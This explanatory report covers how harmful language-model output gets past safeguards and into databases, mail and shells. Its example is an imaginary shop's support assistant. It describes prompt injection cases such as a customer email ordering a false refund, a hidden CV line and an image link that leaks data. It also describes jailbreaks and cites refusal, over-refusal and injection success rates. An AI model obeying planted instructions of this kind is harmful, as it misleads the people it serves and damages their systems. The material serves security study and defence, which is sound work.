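# How harmful output from language models gets past safeguards and compromises connected systems

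## The parts of a system built around a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. After developers train it on an enormous body of writing, it can produce answers, summaries, computer code and commands for other programs. Some of its output is harmful, meaning that it can injure a person who reads it or a system that processes it. Content harm comes from what the text tells a person, such as usable instructions for a crime. System harm is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, secrecy, correctness, and being up and running) that occurs when software processes the text. Developers try to prevent both with safeguards, or guardrails, which are loosely any measures meant to keep a model from producing or releasing harmful output. Some harmful output still gets through, and the damage it does depends heavily on what the developer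 has connected to the model.

### The model and the system around it

On disk, a model is a description of a network plus its weights, which are long arrays of numbers. Red Hat, a software company, explains that other software has to load the weights, send in bytes, and get bytes back. Publishers of the first open models distributed weights in a Python file format that could execute commands when loaded, but model repositories have since moved to a safer format. A model stored in the safer format cannot open a mailbox or delete a file by itself, because it only returns text that something else has to act on.

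In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) define a language model system as including one or more models, along with prompts, safety policies, document retrieval, memory, tool interfaces, monitoring and human operators. They include all of these because the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot (one that runs in isolation from other systems) and dangerous in a program with permission to write to a database.

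An imaginary online shop illustrates the ordinary parts of such a system. It sells kitchen goods and has built a support assistant around a language model. When a customer sends an email, a clerk opens it and asks the assistant to deal with it. The assistant writes a reply, which the shop's software shows to the customer as a web page and also sends by email. The assistant can query the order database for the details it needs to write a useful reply, and it can change records there, for instance to mark an order as refunded. Because orders sometimes get stuck at night, the shop's engineers also let it run maintenance scripts, which are short programs that clear old files or restart a service.

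### From a request to a prompt

Suppose the clerk types "Please answer this customer." The model needs more than this request, so the application assembles a longer text, the prompt, from several sources. The prompt begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to be polite, follow the returns policy and never discuss other customers' orders. The clerk's request follows. Then the application adds the documents it has fetched for this case, which are the customer's email, the order record and a page of the returns policy. Engineers call the fetching step retrieval, and using fetched documents to help a model answer is called retrieval-augmented generation.

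The format that OpenAI publishes for its gpt-oss models shows how an application assembles a model's input. Every message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. What most people call the system prompt goes in the developer message, while the system message holds things like the date and the level of reasoning effort. A special marker opens each message, another separates the role from the content, and a third ends the message. The application then joins all the messages into one sequence.

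This sequence is made of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, stresses that a chat is still only a sequence of tokens for the model to continue. The markers are tokens too, and the model has learned from examples the convention that they divide the chat between speakers. Two models that developers fine-tuned (trained further) from the same base model may use different markers, and either one performs much worse with the wrong set. If the application leaves off the final marker, which opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

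### How the model produces its answer

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a large language model as a network that takes in a context and outputs the probability, P(w | context), that each word w in its vocabulary comes next. In one example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software around the model draws one word from this distribution, a step called sampling, then adds the word to the end of the context and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a token that means stop.

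A setting called temperature, T, lets developers adjust how often the draw picks less likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, "all" rises from 0.44 to about 0.58 and "that" falls to about 0.02. At T = 2, the distribution flattens and "that" rises to about 0.15. Developers can also skip the draw and always take the most likely token.

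Sampling matters for safety because the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs. A test that passes once shows only that a bad output is not certain. If the shop's assistant writes something harmful in one reply out of a thousand, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply over a thousand emails is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Red Hat concludes that the chance of a defect in generated code never reaches zero, so the surrounding system should treat the model's output as untrusted until something has validated it.

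The output may also contain more than the answer. The gpt-oss models write out their reasoning before they reply, in a format that labels the reasoning and the final answer separately. The application's code determines whether users see the reasoning. OpenAI warns developers not to show it, because the company did not train the reasoning to the same safety standards as the final answer and it may contain harmful content.

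### Why instructions and data share one stream

The prompt for the clerk's request contains text from people who warrant very different levels of trust: the shop's engineers, who wrote the system prompt; the clerk, who is an employee; and the customer, who could be anybody. The model receives all of this text as one sequence of tokens. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces many of the security weaknesses of language model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, which lets an attacker put instructions where the developer expected data.

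Prompt injection has been compared to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a careless website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will execute it. The comparison helps up to a point, but David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that it misleads people about the cure. Databases distinguish internally between commands and values, so programmers can use parameterised queries, which send the visitor's text separately as a value that the database engine can never interpret as a command. A language model has no such internal distinction for programmers to use, and only predicts the next token.

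OpenAI's format ranks the roles, with system above developer, then user, assistant and tool, and the model applies this order when instructions conflict. The ranking is useful, but following it is a learned tendency. David C describes training of this kind as an attempt to lay the concepts of instruction and data over a technology that does not distinguish between them. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix the problem as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. That is a judgement about current models, not a proof, but developers designing systems today have no guarantee comparable to the one parameterised queries provide.

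### Tool calls and agents

A tool call is structured output that makes software perform an action. OpenAI's documentation uses a weather service as an example. The developer lists the available functions in the prompt and describes each one and its inputs. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes a message addressed to the weather function, with the city's name as the input, and ends with a token that signals a call. Generation stops there. The application reads the message, runs the function, and adds the result (sunny, 20 degrees) to the sequence as a tool message. It then runs the model again, and the model writes an answer for the user.

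The application, not the model, contacts the weather service, using its own access. Likewise, in the shop, the model writes a database query and the shop's software submits it.

An agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools. Vassilev and colleagues describe the software as a loop that prompts the model, processes its output, perhaps by calling a function, and puts the result into the next prompt. To handle one complaint, the support assistant might look up the order, find it stuck, run a script to restart the dispatch service, look up the order again, and then write to the customer. If an attacker controls the result of one of these steps, the attacker's text is in the prompt for every later step that keeps it.

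### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards forbid, as when the clerk coaxes the assistant into writing instructions for a crime. Prompt injection is text that a model takes as an instruction even though the text's author has no right to instruct the model. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. Natanzi and Tang distinguish the two but accept that a jailbreak can be the goal of an injection.

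Injection is direct when the text comes from the user. The clerk may ask about the order at hand but may not change the shop's rules, so a request that gets the model to ignore those rules and look up a neighbour's purchases is a direct injection. OWASP also counts accidents, in which a user triggers unintended behaviour without bad intent.

Indirect injection arrives in a page, email or file that the model reads. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on real products. Microsoft's Edge browser had a chat sidebar that could read the page a user was viewing, and they found that instructions on the page that the user could not see could affect the model's behaviour. They also noted that an attacker can leave such text on a website for a search to retrieve, trick a user into pasting it, or email it to a system that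 processes mail automatically. In an example from David C, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application.

The shop is exposed to attacks by email because anyone can write to it. A customer's message might contain, below the complaint, a sentence directing the assistant to mark the order as refunded. The clerk has done nothing wrong and might not even read that far. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the primary user is often the victim of an indirect injection, whereas the person who attempts a jailbreak wants the result. Safeguards also face a different problem here, because the instruction doesn't look like a request for something dangerous. Marking an order as refunded is a normal task for this assistant, and the problem is that the instruction came from a customer.

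### What the shop can lose, and where its safeguards sit

Computer security sorts losses under three headings, and they apply well beyond computers.

- **Confidentiality** means that only the right people can read something. A neighbour who opens your medical letter breaches it. In the shop, the assistant might put one customer's address into another customer's reply.
- **Integrity** means that information stays correct and changes only as it should. Someone who alters the amount on a signed cheque breaches it, and so does the false refund.
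- **Availability** means that a thing works when people need it. A cash machine that is out of order on a Saturday night has lost it. The shop loses it if a script deletes the files that its website needs.

Natanzi and Tang add objectives for language model systems, including safety and fairness, and Vassilev and colleagues add a separate category for attackers who want forbidden content from the model. These additions cover much of what this report calls content harm. The three older headings are enough to describe system harm.

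The shop has safeguards at four points. Before the assistant went into service, the model's developer trained the model to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. The shop's engineers wrote rules into the system prompt. An input filter, a separate program or model, inspects the clerk's request and the retrieved email before the model receives them. An output filter inspects what the model has written and can change it, block it or raise an alarm.

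Whatever gets through goes to one of four places. Engineers call such a place, where text takes effect, a sink.

| What the model writes | Where it goes | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| A reply, as a web page | The customer's browser | The browser displays the page and runs any code in it |
| The same reply, as a message | The mail system | The mail system forwards it to another person's inbox |
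| A query or an update | The order database | The database returns records, or stores a change |
| A command | The command shell, a program that executes typed commands | The shell runs the maintenance script |

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* lists all four as places where unchecked model output can do damage. A team that thinks of its product as a chatbot can easily overlook them, because the clerk sees the reply but may never see the query or the command. An output filter that reads only the reply leaves two of the four unchecked. Even a filter that reads everything checks only text, and the order database will carry out any update that the assistant's account has permission to make.

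## When harmful output becomes a security vulnerability

After the shop's order database has carried out a false refund, somebody has to decide whether the failure was a vulnerability in the shop's software or a fault in the model. The shop's engineers have to repair a software vulnerability, but the shop has to wait for the model's developer to repair a model fault, and the developer may not be able to. The two are hard to tell apart, partly because people use the word "harmful" for two largely unrelated kinds of damage.

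### Content harm and system harm

Content harm requires a reader, and the text would do the same damage printed on paper. System harm requires software that processes the text, and it can occur even if nobody ever reads a word. Each kind can occur without the other:

| | No system harm | System harm |
|---|---|---|
| No content harm | An ordinary answer, such as the date a parcel will arrive | An innocuous-looking image link whose address carries a customer's private data |
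| Content harm | Instructions for making a poison, shown to a reader | A phishing email that the assistant sends from the shop's own mail server |

The image link leaks data because a browser loads a picture from another website by sending that site a request containing the picture's full address. If an attacker has got the model to write a customer's phone number into the address, the attacker's server receives the number as soon as the page opens. The person looking at the page sees a small picture, or nothing. OWASP describes a similar leak in which a user asks a tool to summarise a web page, and instructions planted on the page direct the model to collect sensitive parts of the conversation and send them to the attacker.

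The poison instructions, by contrast, change only what the reader knows and leave the shop's database, mail server and website working normally.

A phishing message impersonates a trusted sender to get passwords or money, and it harms the person it deceives no matter who sends it. If a criminal asks a chatbot to write the message and then sends it from a private account, the model has contributed only to content harm. If a shop's own server sends the message, there is also a loss of integrity, because the mail system has used the shop's genuine address to send something the shop never authorised.

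A filter for dangerous topics would probably stop the poison instructions and might stop the phishing email, but it would not flag the image link.

### Three harder cases

OWASP gives the example of a chat feature that writes database queries for its users. One user asks it to delete every table, the model writes the query, and the database executes it. The query is valid SQL and does what the user asked. An administrator retiring an old database might need the same query. Whether it is harmful depends on who asked for it and what that person is allowed to do.

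Under these definitions, deleting data for someone who had no right to delete it is a loss of integrity, and the shop also loses availability once its website has no orders to read. Parameterised queries would not have helped, because they only prevent values from being run as commands, and here the command itself was the problem. The software acted as a confused deputy, which is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

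In the second case there is no attacker. The shop's engineers ask the assistant for a page where customers can search their orders, and the code it writes inserts the customer's search terms directly into a database query. This code is harmful output from the start, because it can damage a system that runs it. It does nothing while it stays in a chat window, but once the engineers put it online, the search page has a vulnerability, even if nobody exploits it for months. Code can be vulnerable regardless of what its programmer intended, and the same is true when a model writes it. OWASP's list of scenarios includes insecure generated code of this kind and invented package names, which can lead a developer to download malware.

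The third case is a false answer. If the assistant tells a customer that a glass dish is safe under a grill and the dish shatters, that is content harm, even though the text looks like the ordinary answer in the table. If it wrongly tells the clerk that a parcel never left the warehouse and the clerk issues a refund, that is also content harm, with a financial cost. The order record is now wrong, which resembles a loss of integrity, but the model's text affected only the clerk, and the database processed a command the clerk was entitled to give. If the assistant had made the same mistake and issued the refund itself, the result would have been system harm.

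The distinction matters because the remedies differ, even though the shop loses the same money either way. The clerk needs an easy way to check where the parcel is, while the assistant needs a limit on the refunds it can make.

### Red Hat's argument

Red Hat argues that a system has a security vulnerability if it uses a language model's output in a way that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Engineers can usually address such a vulnerability, but Red Hat does not consider unsafe output alone to be a vulnerability that anyone can patch. Developers can train a model to keep to its original instructions and add restrictions to its prompt, but in Red Hat's view people can always get around these measures, so no update will remove prompt injection completely.

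One example is a system that asks a model for code to draw a diagram, then compiles and runs it. Engineers can run and analyse the code in a sandbox, or scan it with static analysis tools, which look for flaws without running it. These measures don't make the model write bad code less often, but they greatly reduce the harm that code can do.

One way to apply the argument is to imagine that the attacker writes the model's output by hand. If the shop's database would then lose its records, the shop has a vulnerability, even if the model usually behaves well. OWASP similarly advises treating the model as any other user and validating what it sends to other components.

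Taken literally, Red Hat's criterion is a little too narrow, because it refers to output that does damage, and a vulnerability exists before anyone exploits it. The diagram example suggests that Red Hat means output that could do damage. A more serious weakness is the inference that a flaw is not an ordinary vulnerability because nobody can patch it. Manufacturers sometimes find flaws they cannot fix in chips they have already sold, and security teams still record those flaws as vulnerabilities and work around them. So the impossibility of a patch cannot fully explain why a flaw is not an ordinary vulnerability.

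The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system assigns a number to each publicly known vulnerability in a product, so that vendors and defenders can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that hostile prompts, poisoned training data and data leakage look like vulnerabilities but do not fit the CVE definition when the "product" is a model. It would assign the numbers to applications and to the software frameworks that run models. Participants at a CVE Board meeting, discussing draft guidance on when an AI flaw should get a number, also emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

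NVIDIA and Red Hat both have a commercial interest in this position. NVIDIA publishes its own models, and Red Hat sells the kind of AI platform its article recommends. Their position also leaves most of the repair work to others. This is a reason to take the obvious objection seriously, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

### What if the seller promised a safe model?

A buyer could object that the developer advertised and sold the model as one that declines harmful requests. When the model complies with such a request, it fails to do what the developer said it would, and most people would call that a defect. On this view, being unable to patch the model does not excuse the developer, just as it would not excuse a company that sold faulty locks.

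The buyer is right about the defect. Red Hat itself accepts that a safer model makes a system more secure, and it advises companies to measure models' safety before choosing one. A developer that overstates how reliably its model refuses has misled its customers, who may have a complaint against it whether or not security engineers call the failure a vulnerability.

But the shop can't tell from the complaint what to repair. Further training can make the model do the wrong thing less often, say on one email in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand. The shop can't do that training on a model it rents, and it can't confirm that the rate has reached zero. It can remove the assistant's permission to delete tables, and then no output can delete them, however the attacker obtained it. One incident can therefore expose both a defect in the developer's product and a vulnerability in the shop's,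 and repairing the defect would not remove the vulnerability.

Restricting a model's permissions helps much less when the harm comes from the content itself. If a chatbot gives a reader instructions for making a poison, there is no database permission to withdraw. The only remedies are better refusals and better filters, and whoever trains and runs the model controls most of those.

### OWASP's category, and its fall from second place to tenth

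OWASP calls the shop's side of the problem improper output handling, meaning insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before the application passes it to other components. Sanitising text means removing or neutralising the parts that software might act on. OWASP reasons that prompts can control what a model writes, so an application that passes the output along unchecked in effect gives its users indirect access to the components that receive it. For example, a customer who can influence what the shop's assistant writes to the command shell has something close to access to that shell.

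OWASP separates output handling from overreliance, which means depending too much on the accuracy and appropriateness of what a model writes. The false answer about the glass dish belongs under overreliance, and the unchecked deletion query belongs under output handling. These categories closely but not exactly match content harm and system harm, because poison instructions given to someone who wants them are harmful content but involve neither mistake.

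OWASP's *LLM02* ranked "insecure output handling" second in the 2023–24 edition of its list. Output handling fell to fifth in the 2025 edition and to tenth in the edition OWASP (2026) published in August, a ranking Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* also reports. Overreliance had its own entry in 2023–24, in ninth place. In 2025 the ninth entry was misinformation, and OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* advised companies to train human reviewers against overreliance.

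Although the entry fell in rank, its scope grew, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new edition. The entry now covers terminals and programming tools that obey control codes hidden in a model's text, and programs that automatically fetch whatever a model's output links to, which is how the image link leaks data. Invicti says the entry ranks lower because the other risks became more urgent. The ranking alone can't show whether that is right or whether the problem is shrinking, because it gives only the order of the risks and not their size.

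OWASP also changed its ranking method, checking its community's vote against incident data for the first time. It collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counts for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. The largest difference between the two was on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote, near the top in the incident data, and seventh in the final list.

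Invicti reports that the new edition focuses less on readers believing misinformation and more on wrong answers leading to wrong actions. In one of its examples, a coding assistant files an urgent ticket about a nonexistent flaw in a program, and the engineer on call spends three hours looking for it. An agent's false statement may both mislead a person and trigger a tool call, so the boundary between misinformation and output handling is harder to apply than it was in 2025. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says companies should assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and should put enforceable controls on what these systems can access, decide and do.

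### MITRE's category, and why MITRE tells people not to use it

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, maintains a second catalogue called Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE. While a CVE number refers to one flaw in one product, a CWE number refers to a type of mistake that may cause thousands of separate flaws, such as pasting a visitor's text into a database query. Whoever writes a CVE record normally adds the CWE number of the underlying mistake.

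MITRE's *CWE-1426* covers improper validation of generative AI output. It applies to a product that uses a generative AI component whose behaviour nobody can directly control, and that does not sufficiently check whether the output fits the "intended security, content, or privacy policy". The word "content" makes the entry broader than Red Hat's criterion. If the shop forbids its assistant to insult customers but never checks its replies for insults, the shop's product seems to have this weakness, even though no data has leaked and no record has changed. This partly supports the disappointed buyer. However, the weakness is in the product that uses the model, and MITRE first recommends that the product handle the output in an untrusted or unprivileged space.

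MITRE nevertheless discourages people from assigning CWE-1426 to real vulnerabilities. Its AI working group wrote the entry in June and July 2024 and published it quickly, expecting to revise it later. MITRE also worries that people will misread the entry, which covers only validation, whereas prompt injection is an attack that can exploit many different weaknesses. If a model's output reaches a command shell and runs there, the root cause is command injection, which had its own CWE number long before chatbots existed. If the product should have escaped the output (marked special characters so that software displays them instead of acting on them), an older CWE number covers that too.

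According to MITRE, many vulnerabilities that people call prompt injection appear to be ordinary injection flaws in which the hostile text arrives through a model. It compares them to second-order SQL injection, where an attacker first stores some SQL somewhere harmless, such as a user name, and a program later copies it into a query. The program makes the same mistake whether the text came from a visitor, a stored record or a model.

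Newer editions have not resolved the difficulty. In April 2026, version 4.20 added a group of four weaknesses specific to AI, including CWE-1426. MITRE's *CWE CATEGORY* page for the group acknowledges that common attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses, and that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from mistakes found in most kinds of software. MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) announced a larger revision in October. Its changes include a way to record that two weaknesses overlap, which could suit CWE-1426 because it shares much with the older injection entries.

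In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) tried to match each risk on OWASP's 2025 list with CWE entries. For improper output handling, they chose the entries on escaping output and on unsafely rebuilding data objects from untrusted text, but left out CWE-1426. They found no equivalent for misinformation, which they attribute to the way models generate text rather than to a flaw in the code.

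A few records use CWE-1426 anyway. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists three, all from 2025:

- Microsoft used it for a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software, that let an authorised attacker bypass a security feature. Microsoft rated the severity 5 out of 10 and listed version 1.105.0 as the first unaffected one.
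- Mattermost, which makes workplace chat software, used it for an AI plugin that did not restrict which internet domains the model could ask to contact. By means of a prompt injection, one user could extract data from a server that another user had access to. The severity was 3.
- Mattermost used it again for a plugin that failed to enforce access permissions, so that users could find out when other people had read a channel. The severity was again 3.

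The last record describes a permissions failure and doesn't mention generated text, which is the kind of misfiling MITRE was worried about. The Microsoft record is the most relevant to the buyer's objection, because a protective feature failed and Microsoft treated the failure as a vulnerability. But that feature was part of the software around the model. In all three cases the vendor released a new version of an ordinary program, and no record mentions retraining a model.

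Three records can't show how common the problem is, since MITRE advises filing most such cases under other numbers. The same practice may have lowered OWASP's incident count. According to Invicti, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident data alone, and OWASP attributes this to companies defending against it so heavily that few clean cases reach the public databases. That may be true, but the count will also be low if the people who write the records follow MITRE's advice and file the underlying mistake instead of the attack, because some prompt injections will then be hard to recognise in those databases.

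### What OpenAI pays researchers to report

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws. Its rules show which failures a company is willing to take responsibility for fixing. In 2024, OpenAI did not accept or pay for reports about its models' behaviour through its bounty programme, and directed researchers to a feedback form instead.

OpenAI (2026) now runs two reporting programmes. The older one handles security vulnerabilities, including any flaw that gives users access to features, data or functions beyond their permissions. The second, opened in March 2026, covers abuse and safety risks that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of prompt injection when an attacker's text reliably takes over a victim's agent, such as ChatGPT Agent, and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. Researchers can also report other potentially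 harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the harm is plausible and material.

Jailbreaks are outside the new programme. OpenAI will not pay, for example, for reports of a model using rude language or returning information that anyone could find with a search engine. It does run private campaigns on particular kinds of content harm, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI may also pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition is similar to Red Hat's question of whether anyone can patch the flaw.

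Yet OpenAI also pays for reports of agent hijacking, which according to Red Hat nobody can fully patch in the model. This makes sense because OpenAI supplies both the model and the system around it for ChatGPT Agent, so it can restrict what the agent may do even if it cannot stop every injection. The programme covers OpenAI's own products. If the kitchen shop builds an assistant on a rented model and connects it to the order database, the shop's engineers should expect to do the repair, because the shop made the connection.

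They should also be careful about borrowing OpenAI's threshold. A hijack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify, which is reasonable for a company that has to reproduce each report before paying. But someone who attacks the shop by email can keep trying. If an injection works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, twenty emails give the attacker a chance of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, of getting at least one false refund.

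## Safeguards inside the model

How often a planted instruction works depends first on how the developer trained the model, and then on the rules the shop adds in the system prompt. These safeguards influence what the model writes, but they don't change what the order database will accept.

### How a model learns to refuse

A model that has only been through the first phase of training has no particular habit of refusing. *Safety and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* (Akiri, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) divides training into three phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict missing pieces of text from an enormous collection. In that collection, answers tend to follow even dangerous questions, so the model tends to answer them too.

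In the second phase, instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller set of requests with good responses. Some of these examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, and training on them makes the words of a refusal more likely after such requests. The model generalises from the examples, so it also declines many requests that they don't cover.

The third phase is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Akiri and colleagues consider the most critical for safety. People grade the model's outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the grades. In a common version, annotators see two responses, A and B, to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each response a score, r, and the developer fits the scores so that

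P(annotators prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a two-point lead means the higher-scoring one is preferred about 88% of the time. If annotators consistently prefer a refusal over instructions for making a poison, the refusal gets the higher score. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

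Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can be trained with a further method, often called deliberative alignment. The developer writes a policy on what the model should answer, refuse, or answer in part. The model is trained on examples that work through the relevant parts of the policy before replying, and a grader with access to the policy scores the model's replies. The model can then apply the policy to a request unlike any of its examples. But a misleading prompt can steer the reasoning to the wrong conclusion, because the reasoning is also generated text.

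### Training a model to rank instructions

Training a model to refuse requests for poison recipes doesn't stop it from issuing a false refund, because a refund looks like routine work. To prevent false refunds, developers train the model to follow the ranking of roles in its prompt. In a typical training example, the system prompt sets a rule, a lower-ranking message contradicts it, and training rewards the model for following the rule. The model should treat an instruction inside a retrieved email as information about what the customer wants, which the clerk or the shop's rules may or may not allow.

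OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 Mini before and after reinforcement learning on conflicts like these. On its internal test of conflicts between developer and user, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.95. The score for conflicts between system and user rose from 0.84 to 0.95, and the score for conflicts between system and developer stayed at 0.86. The model did as well as before on a set of hard science questions, but its win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 0.71 to 0.66. The training helped a lot with the conflicts that matter most to the shop, but the model still resolved some conflicts wrongly.

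Anthropic trains its Claude models to resist indirect prompt injection. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, the company placed malicious instructions in simulated web content during reinforcement learning and rewarded Claude for identifying and refusing them.

### What a system prompt adds

A system prompt lets the shop add rules without further training. Its engineers can write that the assistant must never discuss other customers' orders, and the model will usually comply because it has learned to follow system prompts. However, the rule is only text in the model's input, and no component checks the output against it, so the system prompt can't block a reply that includes a neighbour's address. A database permission, by contrast, is enforced regardless of what the model writes.

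System prompts make a measurable difference. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests published at release, gives results for the model with and without one. The model had no system prompt on the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, and a near-final version of the claude.ai system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chatbot. It gave harmful responses to 3.66% of harmful requests on the API and 1.46% on claude.ai. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, it behaved appropriately throughout in 69% on the API and 90% on claude.ai, where the system prompt told it to avoid naming methods and to keep its responses concise.

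The comparison is imperfect because the API results mix runs with and without written reasoning, while the claude.ai results all include it. But Anthropic credits the system prompt with the improvement and encourages developers who use the API to write comparable instructions. The shop uses the model through the API, without claude.ai's system prompt, so it should expect results closer to the API results until it writes its own instructions.

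Natanzi and Tang advise developers to treat system prompts as configuration that an attacker may recover, and to keep secrets out of them.

### Why training cannot rule out a harmful answer

The mathematics of the third training phase shows one reason. Call the strength of the penalty for drifting β, and let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives a response y. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability is

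p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

The exponential is never zero. Training can make a harmful response very unlikely, but any response that was possible before remains possible.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to comply with a request or refuse it, β is 1, and the refusal scores five points higher. The trained model then complies with probability 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.7%. If a user rewords the request in a way that was absent from the reward model's training data, and the refusal then scores only one point higher, the probability of compliance rises to 27%. These scores are invented, and real training only approximates the formula.

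 The example still shows why the wording of a request can matter as much as its content.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied models that are now several generations old, describes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict so that the model complies. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more languages, formats and subjects than safety training does, so a model may understand a harmful request in a form it never learned to refuse.

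Developers have trained models much more heavily since then, but similar failures persist. Anthropic found that Opus 5's failures in several areas were concentrated in requests presented as a mockup, fiction or role-play, where the model was more likely to write content it might otherwise have refused.

Jailbreak resistance doesn't improve steadily from one model to the next either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes that model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI saw regressions in jailbreak resistance while developing its two successors, and then adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, according to the November system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

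### How often current models refuse

Anthropic's basic test sends the model single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. A response fails if it facilitates the harm that the user asked for. The simulated user gets no second try, and Anthropic leaves out the real-time monitoring that it uses in its products. A companion test measures over-refusal, the share of sensitive but legitimate requests that the model declines. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives these results:

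| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not offered | 0.03% | not offered |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

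On the API, Opus 5 gave harmful responses more often than the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes the gap mainly to questions about illegal drugs and disordered eating, where Opus 5 sometimes gave more practical detail than it should have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports a further slight increase in harmful responses, mainly to questions about drugs.

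Longer conversations are harder to handle safely than single requests. To test them, policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. On child safety, Opus 5 responded safely to every harmful request sent on its own, but on the API it behaved appropriately throughout only 86% of the longer conversations. The two tests use different grading, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap.

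Models can also refuse harmful requests less reliably when they have tools. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the share of harmful chat requests that the model answered rounds to 0.00, or 0.01 to 0.02 when testers added a user jailbreak. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for agents, the violation rate was 0.30. The requests differ between the tests, but a company that looked only at the chat results would badly overestimate how reliably its agent will refuse. Among the models that Anthropic compared in agent settings, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often. It also helped most often with legitimate security tasks and with dual-use ones, which serve both defenders and attackers.

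Google publishes less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card gives automated safety test results as changes from Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives them as changes from Gemini 3 Pro. The Flash card indicates that the newer model performs about as well as the older one, with few unjustified refusals, but these relative scores don't show how often either model fails.

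Comparing different companies' published rates is risky because each company chooses its own requests and its own definition of failure.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on the setting and on how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reported success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

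Repeated attempts are not independent. If they were, an attack with a 17.8% chance of success on each try would almost certainly succeed within 25 tries. The measured rate is lower, which suggests that the model resists some attacks nearly every time and fails quickly against others. An attacker who sends the shop twenty emails probably has a worse chance than if the attempts were independent, but still a much better chance than an attacker who sends one.

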